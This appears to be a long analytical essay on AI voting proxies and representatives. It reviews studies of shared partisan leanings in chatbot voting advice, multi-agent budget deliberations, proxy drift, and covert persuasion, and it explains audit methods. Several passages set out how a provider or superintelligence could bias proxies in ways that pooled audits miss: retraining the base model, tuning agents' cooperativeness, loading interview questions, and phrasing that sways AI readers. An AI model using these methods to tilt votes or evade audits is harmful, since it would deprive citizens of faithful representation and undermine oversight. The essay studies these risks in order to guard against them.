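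This can happen without anyone intending it. If engineers train the superintelligence to write clear motions and treat a motion's passing as a sign that it was clear, the system will gradually learn whatever phrasing the proxies favour, whether or not that phrasing helps citizens understand the plan. Hall compares the danger to the way websites came to be written for search engines.

A pooled audit would catch a phrase that swayed AI readers but not people, because the citizens in the sample would say they had wanted something else. It would miss a phrase that swayed both, because citizens and their proxies would then agree. Democracies have always allowed ordinary persuasion, but this persuader would be far more capable than its audience and would be trying to influence the instructions it receives.

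Hall suggests telling delegates to judge what a proposal would require and to discount claims about who supports it. Another suggestion is to warn users when small changes of wording reverse the advice. An election authority could build on the second idea by having several independent writers restate each motion and running the proxies on every version. If the result depended on the version, citizens would vote on the motion themselves. This should work well against loaded phrases but less well against missing facts, because writers can't add a fact they don't know.

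### Menus of policies and AI representatives

Mutual funds have tried a much simpler way of giving investors a say. A fund pools many investors' money, and its manager normally votes all the shares. Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street now let some investors choose from a menu of voting policies (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, 2025). One policy might follow standard principles of corporate governance, and another a religious tradition.

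Few retail investors join these programmes. Only 2 percent of those eligible joined Vanguard's pilot. More than 100,000 people joined Exxon's programme in its first six months, according to Bloomberg Government's *NYC Pension Asks Exxon to Alter ‘Self-Interested’ Voting Program* (2026), but Exxon has over 6 million shareholders, so the proportion was similar. If citizens were as passive, the state would have to enrol them by default for a proxy system to reach most of them, and most would probably keep whatever settings the provider had chosen.

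A written policy has a clear advantage over an AI voting proxy because anyone can read it and compare the votes with it. But investors have to accept each policy as a whole. An investor who generally favours climate measures can't make an exception for the industry she works in. The proxy advisory firms also design and administer these policies, so investors who choose different policies may still depend on the same few advisers.

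Fulay and colleagues propose giving each investor an AI representative instead. Investor *i* supplies a description of her preferences, *x*ᵢ, by answering questions. A language model reads it together with a proposal *p*, and estimates the probability π(*x*ᵢ, *p*) that she would support the proposal. The fund weights each estimate by *v*ᵢ, the investor's share of the money in the fund, and adds them up:

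estimated support = Σ *v*ᵢ π(*x*ᵢ, *p*).

In one version of the design, all investors share the same model and only their descriptions differ, so a bias in the model would carry over in full to the fund's total. If the model overestimated every investor's support for some type of proposal by 3 percentage points, the fund's total would also be 3 points too high.

The damage depends on how the fund turns the total into votes, which Fulay and colleagues leave open. If the fund splits its votes in proportion, the error moves 3 percent of them. If it casts all its votes with the majority, the error changes no votes when true support is 60 percent, but switches all of them when true support is 49 percent. Splitting the votes is therefore safer when the proxies may all lean the same way.

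Fulay and colleagues did not test their proposal in an experiment, so nobody knows how well it would work. They want each representative to report its votes, explain them and accept corrections, which would help investors catch plain misunderstandings. A tilt in the votes is harder to catch this way, because the model that cast the vote also writes the explanation and can probably find a reasonable argument for either side. Early in the paper they call such representatives "incorruptible", but they later warn of manipulation and capture, and Hall's results support that warning.

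They also hope that representatives will eventually vote as investors would if they had the time and knowledge to study each proposal. That could produce better decisions, but it would remove the simplest test of a proxy, which is to ask its owner whether she agrees with its vote. A provider could answer any complaint by saying that the investor would agree if she knew more.

Their strongest argument is that most small investors have no say. A representative that gets some votes wrong may still serve them better than having none, and a large pilot among shareholders would be a sensible way to test this. The argument is weaker for citizens who already vote, since they would be giving up a vote that works.

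### Voters have always relied on intermediaries

Someone might object that AI voting proxies are nothing new, because voters have always taken guidance from parties, newspapers, unions and well-informed friends. Exxon makes a similar argument for its own programme. Institutional investors have used advisers for decades, and some fund managers already let clients vote with the board automatically. As You Sow has a service, As You Vote, that casts its members' votes in line with its progressive agenda.

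Voters can rely on other people and still be in charge. A union member who follows her union's advice may get closer to what she wants than if she had worked through the ballot alone. But she knows whose advice it is, she can ignore it, and the union is usually not the body she is voting on.

In 2019 Exxon urged the SEC to prohibit investors from voting automatically on advisers' recommendations, and the Comptroller's office quoted this back to the company in 2026. Exxon replied that it had objected to institutions handing their clients' votes to firms that owe those clients no duty, whereas the participants in its programme own their shares and its directors owe shareholders a duty. The distinction is fair, but a duty to shareholders in general doesn't oblige the directors to vote as any particular participant would wish, least of all on whether to limit the directors' own power.

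Traditional intermediaries also tend to work in the open. When ISS advises its clients to oppose a merger, the company can find out and respond. A biased AI voting proxy would answer each citizen separately and in private, so people on the other side of an issue might never learn that there was advice to rebut.

Competition also helps, and Exxon has a point when it says its critics can start their own programmes. Citizens who distrusted their proxies could likewise switch to another provider. But they would first have to notice that something was wrong, and switching would help only if the new provider's proxies were not biased in the same direction.

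## Chatbot voting advice in Japan and Europe: rival models that lean the same way

Nobody has run rival voting proxies in a public election, so the closest evidence on whether they would share a bias comes from chatbots that people ask for voting advice. Researchers have asked chatbots from competing companies the same questions, and the answers often favoured the same parties.

In engineering, a common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes many supposedly separate systems fail in the same way at once. Such a failure among AI providers would remove much of the protection that competition offers, because a bias shared by every provider would do as much damage as a monopolist's.

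### Japan's snap election

Japan's prime minister called the February 8, 2026 election four days before the campaign began, and the parties published their manifestos days before the vote. There were eleven parties to compare, and news media reported that more voters were turning to chatbots.

In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) tested what chatbots might have told such voters. (Hall is the political economist who built the shareholder delegates.) They wrote prompts for 1,100 kinds of voter, combining two genders, eleven regions, town or country, and 25 political profiles. One profile gave no opinion, and each of the others gave a single left- or right-leaning opinion on one of twelve issues. The prompt told the model to search the web and choose one party. Miyazaki and Hall repeated this daily during the last week of the campaign,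 for a total of 36,300 synthetic voters.

The study used five models from three companies: GPT-5 Mini and the older GPT-4o Mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. The two Grok versions are the same model, but one also searches the social network X, so the study covered four distinct models.

A voter's opinions on the main issues moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details moved them by only 0.5 to 7. If the voter supported changing Japan's pacifist constitution, a model was 50 to 68 points more likely to recommend the governing Liberal Democratic Party. If the voter opposed the change, it was 37 to 98 points more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party. Economic opinions had smaller effects, spread over more parties.

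The table gives the change, in percentage points, in a model's chance of recommending the Communists, compared with a voter who gave no opinion.

| Voter's opinion | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini | Grok (without X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pacifist constitution | +54 | +66 | +37 | +97 |
| Be cautious about an espionage law | +57 | +67 | +85 | +91 |
| Ban corporate donations | +34 | +85 | +88 | +98 |
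| Cooperate with China | +1 | +60 | +42 | 0 |
| Accept more foreign workers | +1 | −7 | +6 | −1 |

The Communists were a reasonable match for most of these voters, but never the only one. On every issue where they took a left-leaning position, at least one other party took the same position, most often the Social Democrats. In Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026), Hall argues that simple matching would have spread these voters over several parties. Instead, the models kept choosing the Communists, who hold about 0.9 percent of lower-house seats.

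GPT-5 Mini and Gemini recommended the Communists to many pro-China voters, perhaps because of the party's name. The party was not a good match for them, because it had told a newspaper survey that it was neutral about strengthening relations with China, while two other parties clearly favoured doing so.

The pattern disappeared when the voter gave no opinion. Four of the five models then recommended the Communists less than 2 percent of the time, and GPT-5 Mini did so 7 percent of the time. Three models often chose the Liberal Democrats. A company that tested its model only with neutral voters would have missed the pattern. An individual voter would have missed it too, because a woman who wants to keep the constitution and is told that the Communists agree with her has received accurate advice. Someone would have to compare the advice given to thousands of people to see it.

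The design probably exaggerates the pattern, though. A voter who gives one opinion will often fit several parties equally well, so a slight preference that the models share settles every tie the same way. A proxy with a full record of its citizen's views would face fewer ties, but it would still face them whenever a ballot question fell outside the record.

### What the models could read

Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to the websites the models could use. The Communist Party publishes a newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata* (Red Flag), on a fully open website, with signed editorials and a layout much like a commercial paper's. Many large Japanese newspapers ask AI companies not to crawl their sites, to protect their copyright. The party's site was among the five most cited sources for four of the five models, and the fifth, Gemini, almost never gave links.

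In a separate test, Miyazaki and Hall asked the models to classify 30 web addresses as news media or public relations. The models almost always recognised newspapers and broadcasters, but they sometimes classed parties' pages as news. It is debatable whether classing *Akahata* as news is a mistake, since it calls itself a newspaper.

The paper's data fit this explanation only in part. Both versions of Grok relied mostly on national newspapers, which the models could evidently still reach, while GPT-5 Mini relied more on party websites. If party websites were the main cause, GPT-5 Mini should have favoured the Communists most, but Grok did. The increase, averaged over the twelve left-leaning opinions, was about 60 points for Grok and 53 for GPT-5 Mini.

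On March 11, Miyazaki and Hall repeated the experiment on four models, with web search on and then off. Without search, a left-leaning opinion still made every model more likely to recommend the Communists. The effect was as strong as before, or slightly stronger, in GPT-4o Mini and Grok, and much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini.

They then tested the four most powerful models available on March 17. With search on, left-leaning opinions raised the Communists' chances by 39 to 60 points. Turning search off made little difference to three of the models: the effect went from 56 to 60 points in GPT-5.4, from 46 to 40 in Grok 4.20 and from 43 to 42 in Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro can't be compared in this way because it refused to answer 96 of 100 requests without search. These tests were smaller, and by then models with search could read about the election result.

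The appendix therefore calls the link to the Communists a structural feature of the models, which is hard to reconcile with the main text's emphasis on websites. APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, goes further and says that the sources models can access drive the results. That claim is too strong, because live sources probably explain part of the effect in GPT-5 Mini and the older Gemini but little of it in the other models. All the models may also have been trained on text from the party's open archive, but nobody has tested this.

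### The Netherlands and Germany: the best-known party on each side

The Dutch data protection authority ran a similar test before the election of October 29, 2025. It compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established voting tools that match people's answers to a fixed set of questions with the parties' positions. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that the authority built 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked the chatbots to advise these imaginary voters.

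*AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56 percent of cases. For one chatbot the figure was over 80 percent. Parliament had 15 parties, each with the same number of profiles, so a perfect matcher would have put one of those two first about 13 percent of the time. The Christian Democrats and the farmers' party BBB almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly.

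The chatbots as a group did not favour the left or the right by much. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share of their recommendations at 30 percent and GroenLinks-PvdA's at 25. The chatbots sent right-wing voters to the PVV and left-wing voters to GroenLinks-PvdA, at the expense of the centre. These biases might largely cancel in a yes-or-no referendum, but in a parliamentary election they would produce a more polarised parliament than voters wanted.

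The authority attributed the pattern to training data that outsiders cannot check and information from the internet that may be wrong or out of date. Its project manager, Joost van der Burgt, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a system built to predict likely words may choose a safe option for each side and fail to distinguish between parties with similar views. This fits the two parties the chatbots recommended most, which were expected to win the most seats based on polls. It is a weaker explanation for why the chatbots recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with little media coverage, surprisingly often. The authority's test measured the pattern but could not show which of these explanations account for it.

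Real voters' answers can produce the same kind of result. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) used survey answers from 6,022 people who voted in Germany's 2025 election. They gave Gemini 3 Flash each person's views on taxes, immigration and climate change, and how much each issue mattered to that person. They then compared its advice with the picks of a simple formula, which chooses the party closest to the voter and gives more weight to the issues the voter cares about. The formula takes the parties' positions from expert surveys.

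Gemini and the formula agreed for just under 70 percent of voters. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of them, compared with about 20 percent for the formula, and the left-wing Die Linke to 2 percent, compared with 5 percent for the formula. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with other parties on the right. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training data because it has received so much coverage.

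They also found that following the advice would have given just over half of the voters a closer match on these three issues than the party they actually chose. The gain was largest among people with little interest in politics. An adviser can therefore help most of the people it advises and still shift the overall result.

### Hungary: different answers to the same question

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in March 2026, a few weeks before Hungary's election. It used data from a Hungarian voting tool to create five voter profiles, each matching one party's positions exactly, so each had a correct answer. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) describes 200 trials, ten for each combination of profile, chatbot and one of two kinds of question.

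When a voter with the positions of the governing party, Fidesz, asked for advice, Gemini picked Fidesz in all ten runs and ChatGPT in five. When the voter had the positions of the main opposition party, Tisza, Gemini picked Tisza once and ChatGPT never did. ChatGPT more often pointed to a small party that was unlikely to enter parliament. Tisza later won a two-thirds majority, but Simon does not claim in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* that the chatbots affected the outcome.

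Identical prompts also produced very different answers. ChatGPT rated a Fidesz-aligned voter's match with another party, MSZP, at 25 to 35 percent one time and 60 to 70 percent another. This randomness can hide a bias. A Tisza-minded voter who asked ChatGPT twice might get two different parties, neither of them Tisza, and conclude that the tool was merely unreliable.

An auditor would therefore have to repeat each question many times. Ten repeats were more than enough for Gemini, because chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between its two profiles in only about 1 in 8,000 tests. ChatGPT's gap is less convincing, because chance would produce one that large in about 1 in 30 tests.

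In *2026 Hungarian Elections and AI* (Arning, 2026), Liberties says it saw no sign of deliberate bias and that the chatbots may simply have had less information about parties other than Fidesz. Both chatbots often discussed parties that were not standing, which suggests that some of their information was old. Old or missing information would most disadvantage new parties and, on a ballot about a superintelligence, new ideas.

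### Three reasons why rivals might agree

Competing companies train their models on much of the same public text. If that text contains many articles about one party and few about another, several models may learn the same imbalance. There is fairly direct evidence from Denmark that training alone can make models lean the same way. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* describes tests of models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families in February and March 2026. The models received no background material, so their answers came from what they had learned in training.

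All the models in the Danish test gave answers to political questions that put them at or left of the centre. The researchers also had chatbots advise fictitious voters built from real candidates' answers. The chatbots recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance too often, and some models never put the Conservatives first. A model's own lean was therefore a poor guide to which parties it would favour as an adviser.

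Rival models can also agree because they search the same websites. This cause is easier to test, since a researcher can switch search off, as Miyazaki and Hall did.

The third possibility is that companies teach their models similar ideas of an acceptable answer. After a model has learned from text, its developer trains it further with example answers and people's ratings to make it helpful and inoffensive. If rival companies reward similar answers, their models may become more alike. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites earlier work in which models started near the political centre and moved left during this later training.

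Barmettler's study gave 66 models a Swiss voting questionnaire. They all landed in a narrow region left of parliament's centre, whether they came from China or the West and whether or not their developers had released them openly. The leading models from 19 families agreed with each other 92.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 88.6 percent for politicians within a single party. This makes it hard to attribute the lean to one company's politics. But Barmettler tested only finished models, so the results don't show whether the models became alike through the text they were first trained on or through later training. To separate the two, researchers would have to test each model before and after the later training.

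| Country | Common training data | Common live sources | Similar training for acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Possible, since the lean survived without search | Part of the effect in two models | Possible |
| Netherlands | Suspected but untested | Suspected but untested | Untested |
| Hungary | Possible | Possible | Untested |
| Denmark | Likely | Unlikely, since researchers supplied no background | Possible |
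| Switzerland | Possible | Unlikely, since every model got the same text | Supported by earlier work |

(The German study covered a single model, so it cannot show why rivals agree.)

Declining to name a party is one acceptable answer, and the companies' models clearly differ in how often they give it. In the main Japanese experiment, GPT-5 Mini declined in 20.2 percent of cases and Grok never did. GPT-5 Mini declined most often when the voter gave no opinion. Among voters with opinions, it declined more often for those on the right (21.1 percent) than for those on the left (16.4 percent), and it declined for 37.9 percent of voters who wanted fewer foreign workers.

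A proxy's refusal would be more serious than a chatbot's, because the citizen would lose a vote. In the power grid vote, the opponents would lose if at least 8 percent of their proxies abstained, all the supporters' proxies voted, and the proxies made no other errors.

### When every proxy reads the same page

Shared live sources can change faster than the other two causes. A company has to train or update a model to change what the model has learned, but a website's owner can rewrite a page in minutes. Any company's proxy that looks up the page will then get the new version. The owner doesn't have to hack anything or even know which proxies use the page.

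In the comparison between the two Groks, adding X as a source lowered the Liberal Democrats' share of recommendations by 1.4 points and the Communists' by 1.0, and raised that of Reiwa, a smaller left-wing party, by 1.9. These changes are modest, but even smaller shifts can decide a close vote.

Political parties have a strong incentive to take advantage of this. Hall expects them to publish material designed for AI models to read and to work with AI companies on how models present the parties' positions. A party that doesn't may become invisible to voters who rely on chatbots. A newspaper can also shift the balance unintentionally by blocking AI crawlers while the parties' own pages stay open.

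When AI proxies vote on a superintelligence's plans, the source they share might be the superintelligence's own forecast of what a plan would do. Ten companies could each build an honest proxy, with different training data and different ideas of a good answer, and all ten could still vote the wrong way because they relied on the same misleading forecast.

Hall suggests that election commissions or neutral organisations publish the parties' positions in a form that AI systems can read on equal terms, and that news publishers negotiate access with AI companies. Both would probably improve the advice. But every proxy would share the official database, so a mistake in it would reach all of them. Parties and journalists could at least find and correct the mistake, because it would be public. Where the superintelligence had written a source, proxies would also need rival accounts from people or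 systems that had not relied on the superintelligence.

### From advice to votes

People can ignore a chatbot's voting advice, and most don't yet ask for it. In a Dutch survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2 percent of adults under 35 said they were likely to use AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9 percent of those aged 55 or older. A proxy would vote unless its citizen stepped in, so the same lean could do much more damage. But a good proxy would have far more information about its citizen than the Japanese prompts included about each voter, and it could ask the citizen when unsure.

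Apart from the German survey, these advice tests used artificial voters. Real people state their views less neatly and don't stop after one question. Companies have also replaced many of the models tested, and the exact percentages will not carry over to their successors, but the Japanese follow-up suggests that the lean can persist through at least one change of model.

Barmettler found that models may also lean differently when deciding policy questions than when choosing a party. Nine models voted on 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026, after reading summaries from the government's official booklets. One refused nearly every question in the main test. The other eight mostly agreed best with parties of the centre and centre-right, although the same models had leaned left on the questionnaire. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

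The rival models also disagreed with each other more than the questionnaire would suggest. GPT-5.4 sided with the Swiss majority in 97.9 percent of the referendums and Grok in 60.4 percent, though some models may have been trained on the results of older votes. Grok voted no 45 times out of 48 and Mistral's model 40 times, on progressive and conservative proposals alike. A proxy that usually voted no would protect existing arrangements, including its own provider's contract. But these models had no citizen to represent, so their votes are at most a guide to how a proxy might vote when its citizen's record doesn't indicate a preference.

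## Agents that speak for people: what the underlying model adds

An AI agent's underlying model still affects how it represents a person. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments by Anthis and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind. They built AI representatives, which they call "pluralistic agents", to discuss AI safety policy.

### Five agents and one budget

In the largest experiment by Anthis and colleagues, five agents argued over how to divide a budget among four priorities. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and personal ownership of data. Each agent represented one of 368 invented characters played by a language model, and interviewed that character before the discussion. Another AI, the Policy Writer, redrafted the budget after each round of messages and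 wrote the final version. The researchers started 6,000 discussions and kept 5,947, dropping the rest because models refused to discuss biological research.

They measured an agent's influence by how close the final budget came to the one its character had wanted. If the character gave priority *i* a share *b*ᵢ and the group gave it *g*ᵢ, both in percent, then

similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |*b*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ|.

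Suppose a character wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each. The differences add up to 40, so the similarity is 80. A score of 100 would mean the character got exactly the budget it wanted.

Every discussion included one agent running on each of five models. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were in between, with no clear difference among them. Anthis and colleagues show these gaps in a chart but don't give figures for them. They do give figures for a repeat of the experiment with 6,000 more discussions, in which all the agents ran on Google's Gemini models.

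| Change to one agent | Effect on similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | +0.36 |
| One step less cooperative, on a ten-step scale | +0.34 |
| States the percentages its character wants | +2.45 |
| Exaggerates those percentages | +2.12 |
| Speaks one place later in each round | +0.44 |
| Runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +1.28 |

(Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no difference.)

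These effects look small, but so does the effect of having an agent at all. Characters' similarity to their own group's budget averaged 75.0, compared with 68.8 for budgets that other groups wrote on the same topic. Being represented therefore raised similarity by about 6.2 points, and the choice between a large and a small Gemini model made a fifth as much difference. The gap between Claude and Mistral was wider. Within the Gemini family, more capable models tended to have more influence, which supports the worry that citizens with cheap proxies would lose to those with better ones.

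A Claude agent with more influence was getting more of what its character wanted, so none of this is capture in itself. No side would gain if every model served a fair cross-section of the public, but if opponents of a plan mostly used a weaker model, they would lose influence even though their agents were loyal.

A provider could use the other levers in the table to favour one side. If it made the agents of people who want strict limits on AI three steps more cooperative, each of those people would lose about one point of influence, even though their agents would still describe their views correctly. A pooled audit that only compared votes with citizens' wishes would miss the bias. Auditors would also need to check whether agents argued equally hard for each side.

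The Policy Writer also matters, because the agents only argued, while this one AI decided what the group had agreed. It always ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, so Claude's advantage was in convincing Gemini. With another model in that role, the agents might have ranked differently.

### What 746 people made of it

Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 Americans, with quotas to match the population on age, gender, race and politics. Each person tried three ways of setting a budget. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

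People rated their satisfaction with speaking for themselves at 7.6 out of 10, with being represented at 6.9, and with the single AI at 6.1. They found being represented about as fair as taking part. They split evenly when asked to compare it with a discussion among humans, which the experiment did not include.

Most participants thought that their agent had represented them accurately and had said only things they would have said themselves. Some still disliked the result, including one who felt that "my agent was steamrolled". People with less cooperative agents were keener on being represented. But if everyone asked for a pushier agent, much of the advantage would cancel out.

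Eighty percent of participants were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate the agents. The survey question was about "people trying to influence the process" and did not mention the company running the agents, so the result doesn't show how much people fear their provider. The good ratings for accuracy are also weak evidence against capture, because each participant watched one agent in one short discussion with nothing at stake, which is far too little to reveal a small bias.

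### Whose choices the models predict worst

To represent someone on a new question, a proxy has to predict what that person would choose. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested this with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from a list of 67. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and had the models predict the choices of the other half.

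The 70 to 77 percent accuracy mentioned earlier comes from this test, in which LLaMA-2 did best. The researchers compared the models with a simple rule that left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and right-wing people always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons.

The models had only details such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation for each person in the test. They predicted what someone of that description would choose, so they would often predict the wrong vote for a woman with unusual views for her group. A proxy that had interviewed her should predict her vote more accurately.

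All six models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and college-educated people's choices more accurately than those of people without a college education. Gudiño and colleagues still found the gap after retraining the models on equal numbers from each group, so it isn't explained by the volunteers being mostly liberal. Some models predicted men's choices more accurately, and others predicted women's more accurately.

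Unequal accuracy can tilt a vote without anyone intending it. Suppose proxies in the power grid vote were wrong 25 percent of the time, roughly the best model's error rate in Brazil. The result would flip if opponents' proxies were wrong just 1.9 percentage points more often than supporters'. Gudiño and colleagues argue that letting people switch between competing models reduces the risk of capture. Switching would not help much here, since conservatives would find the same weakness in all six models.

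In the thesis that reprints this study, Gudiño-Rosero concludes that the question to ask about a digital twin is "accurate for whom". Gudiño-Rosero warns that people who trust their twins may stop trying to understand what they are voting for, and proposes that citizens keep control of the model, code and data behind their own twins. If that proves too hard to govern, the suggested alternative is to build twins of elected representatives from their public records and use them to inform decisions rather than make them.

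The Brazilian test also shows that models can be more useful for estimating what a whole group wants than for voting on one person's behalf. The preferences of a random 5 percent of the volunteers explained about 30 percent of the variation in how popular the policies were overall. When the researchers added a model's predictions for another fifth of the volunteers, the share explained rose to about 75 percent.

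Models also imitate voters more easily when there are only two options. Majumdar and colleagues had models imitate more than 50,000 voters in 363 real-world elections. The models did well in two-way American presidential races but poorly in the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents chose among many local projects competing for a shared budget. By a measure that compares the options in pairs, the models' ballots matched the residents' real ones only 5.7 percent of the time on average. The match was 28 percent for a hypothetical version of the vote in a survey residents took beforehand.

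The models relied heavily on what residents had said about the kinds of project they wanted. Removing that information lowered the match by 18.1 percent, while removing information about their political interests lowered it by only 3.5 percent. A superintelligence would often propose things that citizens had never thought about, so their records would lack the information that helps most.

Changing the ballot format, for instance from approving projects to scoring them, also affected GPT-4o Mini's choices more than people's. Its choices stayed 74.3 percent consistent, compared with 97.1 percent for people. Whoever chose the format would therefore have some influence over how the proxies voted.

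### Drift during debate

A proxy that starts with an accurate record may drift from it when debating other proxies. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) created 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents, each with its own life story. The agents debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, rating the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10 throughout. Some debates included a third agent whose only instruction was "You are an American", so its ratings would show the model's own leaning.

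The partisan agents' ratings moved towards the third agent's, mostly in the first round, while the third agent's hardly moved. When the model leaned towards one party's position, the other party's agent shifted the most. The same thing happened without the third agent. Even two Republican agents talking to each other became more moderate, whereas like-minded people often become more extreme.

Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the model itself. They asked a partisan agent 100 general political questions, collected 20 answers to each, and trained the model on the resulting 2,000 examples. This took less than ten minutes on a single graphics card. Agents built on the retrained model moved towards its new leaning, although their life stories had not changed. This comes close to demonstrating capture through the base model on a small scale. A citizen who inspected her proxy's record after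 such a change would find nothing wrong.

The models were small and old by current standards (GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B), and the agents rated their own attitudes. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), which builds on this work, warns that self-ratings can amplify a model's biases and suggests having a separate model do the rating. It also mentions an experiment in which agents in a simulated social network did form echo chambers, so the direction of drift may depend on how the agents interact. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli in which groups of agents developed biases that no agent had alone, so testing each proxy separately would not be enough.

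Something like drift may have occurred in another Google DeepMind experiment, where agents wrote rules for governing swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest permitted round because the agents already agreed, and 916 of the policies required human approval for some kinds of action. But the agents' characters may have agreed from the start, since a language model had produced their views too.

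An agent can sometimes legitimately change its position during a debate. Anthis and colleagues told their agents that they could do so if the discussion disproved a reason their person had given, and a good human delegate would do the same. But the agent uses the same model that has the leaning to judge whether the reason has been disproved. A safer rule would be for a voting proxy to report the new argument to its citizen and keep the old position until she replies.

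### When nobody corrects the agent

That rule works only if citizens reply, and on Habermolt most don't. Besides interviewing users and stating their opinions, any agent on the site can write a proposed group statement, and every agent ranks all the proposals. The site then picks a winner with the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time and has a rule for cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When someone adds a statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider. The site recalculates the winner whenever a user edits an agent's opinions, rankings or statements.

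Of the ten methods that Low and colleagues compared, this one produced the most representative statements, but the statements were vague. Two AI judges gave them average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily someone could act on them. A superintelligence given an order that vague would have to fill in most of the details itself.

Low and Duys, two of the site's builders, write in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that when users never return, an agent stops representing its user and "instead reflects the firm that built its foundation model". They reason that the agent's memory never covers everything and goes out of date. The agent still has to say something on each new topic, so the base model fills the gaps. As more topics fall outside the memory, more of the agent's opinions come from the model, and agents that share a model begin to sound alike.

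The site's data fit part of this account. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone scored 0.745, while those they wrote after an interview on the topic scored 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive.

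The evidence against any particular firm is weaker. Agents that users hosted themselves, probably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, almost the same as Habermolt's own. Most language models may therefore fill the gaps in similar ways, just as rival chatbots shared leanings when giving voting advice. The comparison involving topic interviews is also rough, because only 33 opinions followed one, and people who sit through an interview may already have more distinctive views.

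Even diligent users have trouble correcting their agent's mistakes. A correction changes what the agent does next but not the opinions it has already given in similar discussions, so the more opinions an agent gives, the more its user has to correct. The site also can't distinguish a user fixing an error from one who has changed her mind. An auditor would need that distinction because only errors count against the proxy.

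Low and Duys expect that people might pay more attention if their agents cast binding votes, and they want discussions to matter enough that people come back. They also want agents to recognise when they are only guessing. For a voting proxy, recognising guesses seems more dependable than relying on people's attention, because a proxy that abstained or asked the citizen when its record didn't cover an issue would leave less room for the base model to influence the vote.

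### Persuading the citizen instead

A provider could have proxies change citizens' minds instead of misrepresenting them. The interview is an easy place to do this. Low and Duys describe a discussion about banning social media for children under 15. A parent will lean towards a ban if her agent asks how worried she is about children's mental health online, and against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers can do online. Her record would show either answer as her own view.

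Long-running covert persuasion seems weak so far. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. After eight weeks, the covert arguments had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

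One point could still decide a close vote. If proxies persuaded 1 percent of a motion's opponents to switch sides, a motion that started with at least 49.5 percent support would pass. But a provider that wanted a safer margin would need a stronger method.

Velez and colleagues argue that experiments overstate the danger to democracy because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be using AI with visible results if it were as persuasive in ordinary life as it is in studies, and finds no evidence that they are.

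This is less reassuring for voting proxies. The covert chatbot had to wait for users to bring up the policy, but a proxy has a reason to raise political questions every week, and its citizen has asked it to explain them. Their conversations could resemble the open persuasion that worked, except that the citizen would think she was getting a neutral briefing. It is unknown whether people are easier or harder to persuade in that situation.

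The AI giving the explanation may also be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AIs with champion debaters and professional canvassers. According to Tadepalli, the AIs moved people's views about 5 points more than these experts did. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate change from a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the 21-point shift faded at the same rate, 8 or 9 points would be left.

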